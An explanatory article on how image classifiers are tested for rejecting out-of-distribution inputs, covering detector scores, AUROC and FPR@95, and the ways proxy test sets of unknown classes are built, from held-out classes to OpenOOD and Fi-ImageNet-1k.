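# Proxy Out-of-Distribution Test Sets for Evaluating Classifier Rejection

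## What does it mean for a classifier to reject an input, and why test it with stand-ins?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers build one by training a model, usually a neural network, on examples that people have labelled. Researchers have long used CIFAR-10 for this, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including dog, ship and aeroplane. A network trained on it will assign even a photograph of a teapot to one of those ten classes.

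The dogs and ships are in-distribution (ID) inputs because they belong to the classes and the kind of data the classifier trained on. The teapot is out-of-distribution (OOD) because it belongs to none of the training classes. *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) points out that a model with a fixed label list misclassifies every such input by definition. High accuracy on the training classes doesn't prevent this.

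For a long time the usual tests could not reveal the problem. In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues observed in *Toward Open Set Recognition* that almost all evaluations in computer vision were "closed set", meaning that every test class was already known at training time. They formally defined the open-set problem, in which unknown classes can appear later. In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a very simple way to detect unknown inputs in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and researchers still use it as a reference point.

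### Scores, thresholds and detectors

A classifier rejects an input when it does not assign it to any training class. Developers can add this ability without changing the classifier itself by using a detector, a second rule that gives each input $x$ a score $S(x)$ for how much it looks in-distribution. They then pick a threshold $\lambda$. If $S(x) \geq \lambda$, the system keeps the classifier's answer. Otherwise, it withholds the answer and does something more cautious, such as passing a medical scan to a doctor.

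Hendrycks and Gimpel took their score from numbers that the network already produces. For each of its $K$ classes a network computes a raw output, the logit $f_c(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The score is the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_{c} \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The $K$ probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "none of these", so the maximum is not a reliable measure of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. The detector still worked reasonably well because real digits tended to score even higher, and how well a threshold separates digits from noise depends only on the order of the scores.

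Softmax discards the absolute size of the logits. Suppose a three-class network produces the logits (10, 5, 5) for one image and (5, 0, 0) for another. The maximum softmax probability is 0.987 for both, because it depends only on the differences between logits. The maximum logit, which is the largest $f_c(x)$, is 10 for the first image and 5 for the second.

The energy score also keeps this information, but it uses all the logits. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines the energy, at its standard setting, as $E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$ and uses $-E(x)$ as the score, which is about 10.01 and 5.01 for the two images above. In a real example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 network assigned a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photographed house number, but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Researchers still use both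 scores. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant-disease images, compares them and gives the same reason for preferring energy.

A separate argument for the maximum logit applies when there are many classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, noted that many of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes look alike. A classifier may split its probability for an ordinary dog photo between two breeds, which makes the photo look unfamiliar to a softmax detector even though both logits are high. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, using the maximum logit instead of the softmax score cut the average share of OOD images accepted from 41.3% to 35.8%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, the two scores performed almost identically.

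Later work has not settled the matter. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, still call the maximum logit the simplest and most powerful method, and report that adding some of the other high logits reduces accepted OOD images by a further 6.73%. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) favours a softmax-type score because the maximum logit ignores all the other classes. I don't expect the formulas alone to decide this, since the result depends on the network and the OOD inputs.

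ODIN, introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), keeps the softmax score but changes what goes into it. It divides all the logits by a constant called the temperature (1,000 in one setting) and shifts every pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. The shift can have a stronger effect on ID images than on OOD ones, so the two groups of scores move apart. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and crops from Tiny ImageNet as the unknowns, the share of OOD images accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. However, Liang, Li and Srikant chose the temperature and the size of the shift using 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset.

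The two remaining detectors measure distance inside the network. Just before computing its logits, a network reduces the input to a list of numbers, its features $h(x)$. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean $\mu_c$ of these features for each training class, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, common to all the classes, that describes how the features spread around their means. The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance to the closest class, with that spread taken into account:

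$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_{c} \; -\,(h(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

Suppose there is one class, with its mean at the origin and two uncorrelated features with standard deviations 2 and 1. A point four units away along the first feature scores $-16/4 = -4$, and a point four units away along the second scores $-16$. The same distance counts for more in a direction where the training data vary less. Lee and colleagues also combine scores from several network layers and add a small perturbation like ODIN's, but the formula above is the core of the method.

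It assumes that the features of each class form a roughly Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and found that the features failed a standard check for normality. Their nearest-neighbour detector does not make this assumption. It scales each feature list to length 1, finds the distance from the new input to its $k$-th closest training example ($k = 50$ for CIFAR-10), and uses the negative of that distance as the score.

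### Measuring how well a detector separates known from unknown

Most papers report AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs the classifier accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

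Both are easy to compute by hand on a small invented set of scores.

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID scores | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| OOD scores | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| ID inputs scoring above this OOD input | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Ten ID and ten OOD inputs make 100 pairs. The bottom row adds up to 84, so the AUROC is 84%. For FPR@95, accepting nine of the ten ID inputs would reach only 90%, so all ten must be accepted, and the threshold is the lowest ID score, 0.52. Six of the ten OOD inputs score above that, so the FPR@95 is 60%.

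So a detector can rank 84 pairs out of 100 correctly and still accept six unknowns out of ten. The second figure depends on a single low-scoring ID input. If that input scored 0.72 instead of 0.52, FPR@95 would fall to 30%, while AUROC would rise only to 87%. One input matters far less in a test with thousands of images, but the lowest-scoring ID inputs still set the threshold. Neither measure accounts for how common unknown inputs are, which matters a good deal in actual use.

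The definitions above treat ID as the positive class, but some researchers treat OOD as positive, so anyone comparing papers should check which convention each one uses. When OOD is positive, "FPR@95" means the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the toy scores, catching that many requires a threshold above 0.96, which rejects seven of the ten ID inputs, so FPR@95 is 70% instead of 60%. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, call the OOD-positive version FNR@95 and warn that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich's 2019 paper on training with extra OOD examples reports it as FPR@95.

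AUROC does not depend on which class is treated as positive because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, swapping the labels and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every comparison between pairs unchanged. The other differences are only in conventions. Lee and colleagues report the share of OOD inputs detected, so their 90.9% corresponds to an FPR@95 of 9.1%. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* uses the energy rather than its negative as the score, so high scores indicate unknown inputs.

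### New classes and new appearances

An input can differ from the training data in two ways. Semantic shift is a change in which classes appear, and covariate shift is a change in how inputs look that is unrelated to their class, such as a change in style, source or camera. Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs of dogs and cats. A photograph of a fox shows semantic shift, and the classifier should reject it. A pencil sketch of a dog shows covariate shift, and the classifier should still label it "dog". A pencil sketch of a fox shows both kinds of shift.

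*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that combines methods from several neighbouring fields, makes the same distinction. Research on OOD generalisation aims to keep accuracy high on inputs like the dog sketch, while OOD detection aims to identify inputs like the fox. Using "OOD" for both causes some confusion, and whether a detector is right to give the dog sketch a low score depends on which aim its developers had.

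Open-set recognition and OOD detection are now nearly the same task, and differ mostly in how they are tested. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual open-set procedure as training on some of the classes in a dataset and holding back the rest as unknowns. Researchers in OOD detection more often train on a whole dataset and take their unknowns from a different one. Yang and colleagues see this as the only real difference and think it is shrinking.

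I think the difference between using held-out classes and using a second dataset matters. Classes held back from one dataset usually share the training classes' image size and general look, so the shift is mostly semantic. A second dataset tends to introduce covariate shift as well as new classes.

### From the stand-in to the inputs that matter

Developers can choose a threshold using ID data alone, as Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues do. They have plenty of examples of known classes, such as dogs and ships, and can look up the score that 95% of them exceed. But they need unknown inputs to find out how many get past that threshold. They care about the unknown inputs the classifier will meet after deployment, and nobody has a sample of this target population at the time of the test.

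Researchers therefore use a proxy test set, a chosen collection of OOD inputs that stands in for the missing ones. Sun and colleagues write that, in practice, OOD often means "a distribution that simulates unknowns encountered during deployment time". Hendrycks and Gimpel had earlier used alphabet characters, black-and-white photographs and random noise to represent whatever a digit classifier might encounter.

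Proxy testing depends on treating a detector's good score on the chosen proxy as evidence that the detector will reject unknown inputs from a target population that nobody has sampled.

In the toy example, the choice of proxy inputs greatly changes both metrics, even with the same classifier, detector and threshold. If the proxy had contained only the five lowest-scoring OOD inputs, the AUROC would have been 98% and the FPR@95 20%. With only the five highest-scoring inputs, the figures would have been 70% and 100%.

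Real detectors' results vary this much between test sets. Sun and colleagues found that a Mahalanobis detector on a CIFAR-10 network accepted 9.2% of house-number images and 83.5% of scene images from Places365. Their nearest-neighbour detector, on the same network, accepted 28.0% of the house numbers and 47.8% of the scenes. The Mahalanobis detector was better at rejecting house numbers but worse at rejecting scenes, so someone who tested on only one of these sets would choose a different detector depending on which set they used.

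Tajwar and colleagues tested maximum softmax probability, ODIN and Mahalanobis on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and no method beat another on all 16. They also built two artificial examples to show why. When the OOD points lay far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes, the softmax detector had an AUROC of 0% and a simple distance detector had 100%. When the OOD points lay close to the boundary, with a few stray training points nearby, softmax reached 100% and distance only 32.5%. The classifiers were 100% accurate on ID test data in both examples.

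AUROC and FPR@95 depend on the OOD inputs only through their scores. Results on a proxy therefore carry over to the target population if the detector's scores have the same distribution on both, even if the individual images differ. Checking this directly would require scores from the target population, and a proxy that meets the condition for one detector may not meet it for another.

The inference can fail because the proxy set contains examples of the training classes. If dog is a training class and the supposed unknowns include dogs, a detector is right to accept them, but the test counts this as an error.

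It can also fail because the test measures something other than the recognition of new classes. Yang and colleagues report the complaint that a detector could do well on early benchmarks by picking up superficial differences between datasets. Such a detector might reject the sketch of the dog and accept the photograph of the fox.

Finally, a proxy without either fault may still not represent the target population. Galil and colleagues argue that most work on OOD detection has used small datasets that look little like the training data, which makes the unknowns easy to detect and makes detectors appear better than they are. They recommend that the OOD classes in a test ideally represent those the model may encounter once deployed.

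## Where do the unknown classes in test sets come from?

Researchers cannot sample the target population, so they find unknown inputs elsewhere. Most take them from an existing dataset. Others withhold some of their own classes, generate images, or search a labelled dataset for mistakes. These methods differ in which properties the known and unknown inputs share.

### Taking another dataset whole

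Researchers most often train a classifier on one dataset and use a second, with different classes, as the unknowns. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and found CIFAR-10 in 87% of them. Of the 63 papers, 34 used SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, as the unknown dataset, and 29 used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Researchers tend to choose these datasets because they are easy to obtain and because using the same datasets as earlier papers makes results comparable.

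For classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, the unknown classes usually come from iNaturalist (wildlife photographs, though the standard test subset shows plants), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures (surfaces such as brick or grass). Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still describe this combination as a widely used benchmark in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*.

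This approach is practical because the classifier stays unchanged, so anyone can download a trained network and test it against a dozen datasets in an afternoon. But almost everything about the images can change along with the class, and how much changes depends on the dataset. Recalcati and colleagues used a temperature-scaled softmax score to test a scene classifier trained on Places365. The classifier accepted 4.5% of SVHN images and 79.7% of ImageNet images, even after they removed the 32 classes that ImageNet shares with Places365.

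Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, object that simple image statistics are enough to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers or scenes. Choosing another dataset of objects is only a partial fix, because each dataset has quirks from how people collected it, and a detector may respond to those.

### Withholding classes from the same dataset

Ahmed and Courville propose training on some of a dataset's classes and using the rest as unknowns, so that the class is the main thing that changes. They argue that this is closer to what users need. A wildlife-identification tool should refer a new species to an expert, but it should keep working with a new camera.

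One study withheld each CIFAR-10 class in turn, training ten versions of the classifier on nine classes each. It measured average precision instead of AUROC because the unknowns were rare. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are unknown, and average precision summarises it over all thresholds. With one class in ten withheld, random scoring would give an average precision of about 10%.

The maximum softmax probability reached 49.1% when deer was the unknown class and only 14.1% when it was automobile. A plausible reason for the lower figure is that trucks remained among the training classes. Accuracy on the known classes was about 96% or 97% in every run, so it did not reveal this difference.

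Ahmed and Courville also built harder tests from groups of similar ImageNet classes, including twelve kinds of hound and six kinds of spider. Withholding one class at a time gave an average precision of 21.2% for the spiders and 42.6% for a group of six kinds of fungus. Random scoring would give 16.7% for either group.

The main drawback is retraining. The same procedure on ImageNet-1k would require training 1,000 classifiers, and it can't test a network already trained on all the classes. The unknowns are also limited to classes that the dataset's creators chose to include.

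Most researchers in open-set recognition withhold several classes at once. The first version of OpenOOD, by Yang and colleagues, includes four such tests: MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with six known and four unknown classes; CIFAR-100, with 50 of each; and Tiny ImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown. CIFAR-100 is a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, and Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet with smaller images.

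### Openness

Researchers often describe the difficulty of such a split by its openness, a measure that Scheirer and colleagues introduced. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) gives the usual formula:

$$O = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\,N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}} + N_{\text{target}}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{train}}$ is the number of known classes in training, $N_{\text{target}}$ is the number of known classes the system must recognise in testing, and $N_{\text{test}}$ is the total number of classes in the test, known and unknown. $O$ is zero when there are no unknown classes. With six known and four unknown classes, $O = 1 - \sqrt{12/16}$, or about 13.4%.

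Some papers use a simpler formula. *Open-Set Recognition Using Intra-Class Splitting* (2019) defines openness as $1 - \sqrt{N/M}$, where $N$ is the number of known classes and $M$ is the total number of classes in the test. The two formulas give different values for the same split, so an openness value means little without its formula. The table applies both formulas to four standard splits that *Open-set Recognition via Augmentation-based Similarity Learning* (2022) describes. In CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, the known classes are the four vehicle classes of CIFAR-10, and the unknown classes are 10 or 50 animal classes from CIFAR-100.

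| Split | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness, usual formula | Openness, simpler formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 33.3% | 46.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57.4% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 62.9% | 72.8% |

Openness depends only on the number of known and unknown classes. Splitting SVHN into six known and four unknown digits gives an openness of 13.4%, the same as a six-four split of CIFAR-10, although telling a 3 from an 8 has little in common with telling a deer from a ship. *Class Anchor Clustering* acknowledges that visual similarity between the known and unknown classes also affects difficulty.

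Experiments have given conflicting results on whether higher openness makes the task harder. In *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (2022), which used 15 known classes of CIFAR-100 and between 15 and 85 unknown ones, the accuracy of a plain linear classifier fell rapidly as the number of unknown classes grew. *Open-Set Recognition Using Intra-Class Splitting* kept six known classes and raised the number of unknown ones from 20 to 200, and all three methods it tested were stable.

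The difference may come from how the two papers measured performance. The first used accuracy, with "unknown" as a sixteenth class. Suppose a system labels 80% of known images correctly and rejects 40% of unknown ones. With 15 classes of each kind and equal numbers of images per class, its accuracy is 60%. With 85 unknown classes, its accuracy falls to 46%, although no individual class has become harder. The second paper used balanced accuracy, which corrects for the changing mix. AUROC doesn't depend on the mix either, so adding unknown classes of the same difficulty should barely change it.

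### How much depends on the split

A dataset can be split into known and unknown classes in many ways. CIFAR-10 has 210 possible choices of six known classes. ImageNet has about $5 \times 10^{290}$ possible choices of 600 known classes out of its 1,000, according to *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2022). Researchers usually average results over three to five random splits, a number that Kirchheim and colleagues call arbitrary.

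They first trained the softmax baseline 100 times on each of five MNIST splits, using different random seeds. AUROC varied between the splits, as expected, but also considerably within a single split. They then ran 1,000 simulations for each of five detection methods on several colour-image datasets. To mimic a normal experiment, they repeatedly drew five results per method from this pool and recorded which method had the highest average.

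Over 10,000 such draws, three methods each had a substantial chance of winning: ODIN, softmax with a temperature, and OpenMax (an older method that adds an "other" class to the network's output). These three usually beat the other two, so five splits can separate good methods from weak ones but can't reliably rank the good ones. Kirchheim and colleagues recommend running many random splits and using them to estimate expected performance.

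Publishing fixed splits is a response that takes less effort. *Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition* (2022) lists the exact classes it used and asks later researchers to use predefined splits too, so that they can compare methods fairly. This removes one source of disagreement between papers. But a method can still score best because it happens to suit those classes, which is why Ahmed and Courville advise against relying on any single split.

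### Choosing classes from a larger label tree

Researchers can keep the standard ImageNet-1k classifier and still choose the unknown classes individually. ImageNet-1k covers only 1,000 of the roughly 21,000 categories in ImageNet-21k, and the unknowns come from the rest. Both datasets take their labels from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning.

Three well-known test sets use this approach. The hard part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, SSB-hard, has 49,000 images in 980 of these categories. ImageNet-O consists of images that the network ResNet-50 confidently misclassified. For ImageNet-OOD, researchers inspected the images to remove any that show an ImageNet-1k class. This approach gives researchers much more control over which classes are unknown than using iNaturalist or SVHN does. It doesn't give them full control over how the images look, because the images did not go through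 the process that produced ImageNet-1k.

Recalcati and colleagues instead sorted the classes of one dataset by their similarity to the classes of another. They objected to treating every ImageNet class as unknown to a Places365 classifier. If such a classifier labels an ImageNet photograph of a bed as "bedroom", most users would call that correct.

One study computed the similarity between each ImageNet class and the Places365 classes from the length of the paths connecting them in WordNet, and counted classes above a threshold as known. Its three thresholds gave 56, 90 and 140 known ImageNet classes. A separate version used manual labels instead, which gave 356 known classes, and added scenes from SUN397. Manual labels can catch pairs like bed and bedroom that path lengths miss, because WordNet doesn't place an object close to the scene where people find it.

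With the temperature-scaled softmax, the share of unknowns accepted rose from 79.7% with no sorting to 85.3% at the sorting threshold that moved 140 classes, even though the classes most like the training classes no longer counted as unknown. This is probably because the known side of the test now contained ImageNet photographs, which the classifier had never trained on. The classifier had to use a lower acceptance threshold to accept 95% of the known images once these were included.

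Sorting also changed which detector scored best. A separate one-class classifier, trained on the network's internal features, had the highest AUROC on every WordNet-sorted version. On the main hand-labelled version it scored 67.5%, against 75.9% for the temperature-scaled softmax. Recalcati and colleagues warn that their labels may partly explain this, because a person who accepts "bedroom" as an answer for a bed may be excusing the network's mistakes.

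Another way to choose classes is by date of discovery, for example by training on species known before a certain year and testing on those discovered later.

### Generating unknown images

Generated unknowns are the easiest to obtain. In the survey by Recalcati and colleagues, 22% of papers used Gaussian noise, in which random numbers either make up a whole image or disturb an existing one. Pure noise can't contain a training-class object by accident, and researchers can make as much of it as they like. But it differs from photographs in so many ways that rejecting it is only weak evidence that a classifier can reject new classes. Ahmed and Courville see some use for such tests as a very preliminary check or for diagnosing odd behaviour in a model.

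Noise added to a training image is a different case, since it produces only covariate shift and a classifier should normally accept the result.

Generated images are used more in training than in testing. Li and colleagues survey methods that crop known images, blend them, or generate new ones to give the network examples of what to reject.

### The OpenOOD suites

OpenOOD has become the common standard because its datasets are fixed, so researchers can compare detectors on the same unknowns. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines four suites, each with its own training dataset. It divides the unknowns into near and far groups, based on content in the CIFAR suites and on measured difficulty in the ImageNet suites.

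| Trained on | Near unknowns | Far unknowns | Unknowns for tuning | Unknowns for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet | TIN-597 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet | TIN-597 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 images from OpenImage-O | ImageNet-800 |
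| ImageNet-1k | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 images from OpenImage-O | None |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1k that takes less compute to train on. OpenImage-O is drawn from Open Images, and NINCO contains 5,879 images that its makers checked by hand for objects from the training classes. TIN-597 and ImageNet-800 provide extra examples for methods that train on unknowns. Their classes do not overlap with the test classes, which the first version of OpenOOD did not ensure.

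These suites mostly use whole datasets as unknowns, though SSB-hard takes its classes from a larger label tree. None withholds classes or uses generated images as unknowns. Two further "full-spectrum" suites keep the ImageNet unknowns but add corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes, which the classifier should accept.

Readers should check which version a paper used. The first version's main unknowns for ImageNet were iNaturalist, ImageNet-O, OpenImage-O and a collection called Species, and it did not include SSB-hard or NINCO. It also treats known inputs as positive when computing FPR@95, whereas v1.5 treats unknown inputs as positive.

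### Finding unknowns among the training dataset's own mistakes

Each of the methods that keep an ImageNet-1k classifier intact takes its unknown images from outside ImageNet-1k. *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a test set from 2026, instead uses mislabeled images from the ImageNet-1k validation set.

One such test set builds on a reannotation of all 50,000 ImageNet-1k validation images. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images contained no object from any of the 1,000 classes. For example, an image might show an animal that no ImageNet-1k class covers, which someone had labeled as the class it most resembles.

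*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) started from 2,597 images that the project had not assigned to any class. Earlier annotators had marked 474 of them as "no ImageNet-1k class" and the other 2,123 as "uncertain". For each image, the new annotators had the original label, the results of a reverse image search and a description generated by GPT-5.4. They also had two lists of ImageNet-1k classes to rule out: those a model ranked as most similar to the image, and those people often confuse with the original label.

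Two annotators independently labeled each image as unknown, known or ambiguous. They could label an image unknown only if they could name what it showed and found no object from any ImageNet-1k class in it. The label stood if they agreed. Otherwise, a third annotator joined them, and they marked the image as ambiguous unless all three reached the same conclusion.

This left 655 unknown images from 522 classes. Another 962 contained a known object, and 980 were ambiguous. The annotators found a known object in 197 (42%) of the 474 images that the earlier project had marked as outside ImageNet-1k, so a single round of checking would have left many known objects in the test set.

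The unknowns include a tayra (a South American relative of the weasel) labelled as a weasel and a concert tuba labelled as a French horn. Some errors are stranger, such as a cloudy sky labelled as wool. All these images came from the same collection process as the known ones, so style and resolution should differ little between the two groups. They also all misled the original human annotators, which makes them a selection of especially confusing unknowns.

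### How much the choice of unknowns matters

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested one strong classifier, EVA02-L, on their set and 13 existing ones. They ran 21 detectors and reported the best result for each set, so a poor choice of detector can't explain a bad result. The last column of the table uses small samples of at most 383 images each, from which the NINCO team had removed images containing ImageNet-1k objects.

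| Unknown dataset | Images | FPR@95, full set | FPR@95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| 360OpenSet | 11,800 | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| COOD | 10,350 | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | – |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% | – |
| Textures | 5,640 | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| Places | 10,000 | 25.3% | 9.2% |
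| SSB-easy | 50,000 | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Species | 10,000 | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | – |

The same classifier therefore accepts about one unknown in 80 or two in three, depending on where the unknowns come from. Changing the detector matters less. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, results for the 21 detectors range from 65.0% to 87.2% with this classifier, a spread of 22 points, compared with 64 points between datasets. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) similarly found in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, using their own datasets, that the choice of unknowns affected results more than the choice of detector.

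The best detector also changes between datasets. Seven different detectors came first on the 11 older sets that have a cleaned sample. These figures are somewhat better than a developer could expect in practice, because they would not know in advance which detector to pick.

Part of the older sets' difficulty comes from known objects that the detector was right to accept. Cleaning those 11 sets lowers their average FPR@95 from 22.6% to 12.2%, which widens the gap to Fi-ImageNet-1k. The new set's small size is not a serious problem, because with 655 images the 95% margin of error is below four points, while the gap to the next hardest full set is almost 17.

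The difference between the datasets is smaller in AUROC. The best AUROC is 84.2% on the full Fi-ImageNet-1k and 83.3% on the full IN1k-OOD, so IN1k-OOD is slightly harder by this measure.

It is also unclear what the 65.0% measures. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the ImageNet training and validation sets came from the same procedure, so the training set probably contains similar mistakes. At the 1.3% rate that Rozumnyi and colleagues found, roughly 16,000 of its 1.2 million images would be affected. A network trained on tayras labelled as weasels may accept another tayra as a weasel because it learned that label in training.

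This can't be the whole explanation, because models that never trained on ImageNet labels did no better. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and classify a picture by comparing it with class names. With ordinary scores such as the entropy of the class probabilities, even the best of these models accepted 71.8% of the unknowns.

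### Supplying names for the unknowns

Vision-language models allow another kind of detector, since a developer can also give them names of things that are *not* training classes. These are called negative labels. Let $a(x,t)$ be a positive number that grows with the similarity between image $x$ and label $t$. With known class names $t_c$ and negative labels $\hat{t}_m$, the score is the share of the total similarity that goes to the known names:

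$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c a(x,t_c)}{\sum_c a(x,t_c) + \sum_m a(x,\hat{t}_m)}$$

Suppose the known names have a total similarity of 3 to a photograph of a tayra, mostly because of "weasel", and the negative labels have a total similarity of 1. The score is 0.75. If the developer adds "tayra" to the negative labels, and its similarity to the photograph is 12, the score drops to about 0.19 and the system will probably reject the image.

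Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several sources of negative labels on Fi-ImageNet-1k, averaging FPR@95 over the eight models. The average was 74.6% with 5,000 WordNet terms chosen for being unlike any known class. It fell to 58.6% with about 19,600 labels from GPT-5.4, which they had asked for 20 easily confused relatives of each known class. With the 522 true names of the unknown classes, it fell to 13.8%.

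So the models can mostly tell these unknowns from the known classes when given the right words. Rozumnyi and colleagues treat the 13.8% as a limit, not the performance of a usable detector, since a developer who could list the unknown classes in advance would have little need for a test with stand-ins.

The ranking of the other two vocabularies depends on the proxy. On iNaturalist plants, the WordNet terms had an FPR@95 of 1.2%, compared with 40.4% for the GPT-5.4 labels. A developer who tested only on those plants would choose the WordNet terms, which do worse than the GPT-5.4 labels on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

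## What makes an unknown class near or far?

A tayra looks much like a weasel, which is an ImageNet-1k class, while most wild plants look like nothing in ImageNet-1k. Researchers would call the tayra near-OOD and the plants far-OOD. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that near unknowns are more common in practice, though they give no counts. A system that detects diseases will often receive data from patients with unusual combinations of them, which are near, and less often from a completely broken sensor, which produces far inputs.

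There is no agreed definition of "near". Researchers use at least six, which can give different answers for the same image.

| Measure | An unknown class is near if | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | people find its content similar to the training data | someone's opinion |
| WordNet distance | short paths connect it to the training classes | class names that WordNet contains |
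| Appearance | its images look like the training images | a way to compare images |
| Model features | its images land close to training images inside a network | a trained network |
| Confusion log probability | networks that have learned both sets of classes still mix them up | labelled unknowns and new training |
| Detection difficulty | detectors often accept it | detector results |

### Human judgement

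Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa (2021) write in *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that datasets are usually chosen by how similar they are to the training data in meaning and appearance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they use CIFAR-100 as the near set and SVHN as the far set. Zhang and colleagues sort the CIFAR unknowns in OpenOOD v1.5 similarly. The near images show specific objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far images show digits, textures or scenes.

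This method takes little effort, and few people would dispute the extreme cases, but it usually puts a whole dataset in one group. CIFAR-100 contains leopards, which resemble the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, but it also contains oranges and oak trees, which resemble none of the ten classes. The oranges count as near only because they are in the same dataset as the leopards.

### Distance in the WordNet tree

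Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, replaced this judgement with a calculation when they built the Semantic Shift Benchmark. They started with a cleaned version of ImageNet-21k, which has about 11,000 classes, and removed the 1,000 training classes. For each remaining class, they added up the lengths of the WordNet paths to all 1,000 training classes. They sorted the classes by this total and chose 1,000 close classes for the hard set and 1,000 distant classes for the easy set.

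This choice doesn't involve a detector, so experiments can test whether the hard set really is harder. Rozumnyi and colleagues' results with the EVA02-L classifier suggest that it is. On the cleaned samples, the classifier's acceptance rate was more than three times as high for the hard unknowns as for the easy ones. On the full sets, the two rates were close because known objects in the test images hid most of the difference. Both sets have 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown classes, so their openness is the same (18.4%) and could not have predicted any difference.

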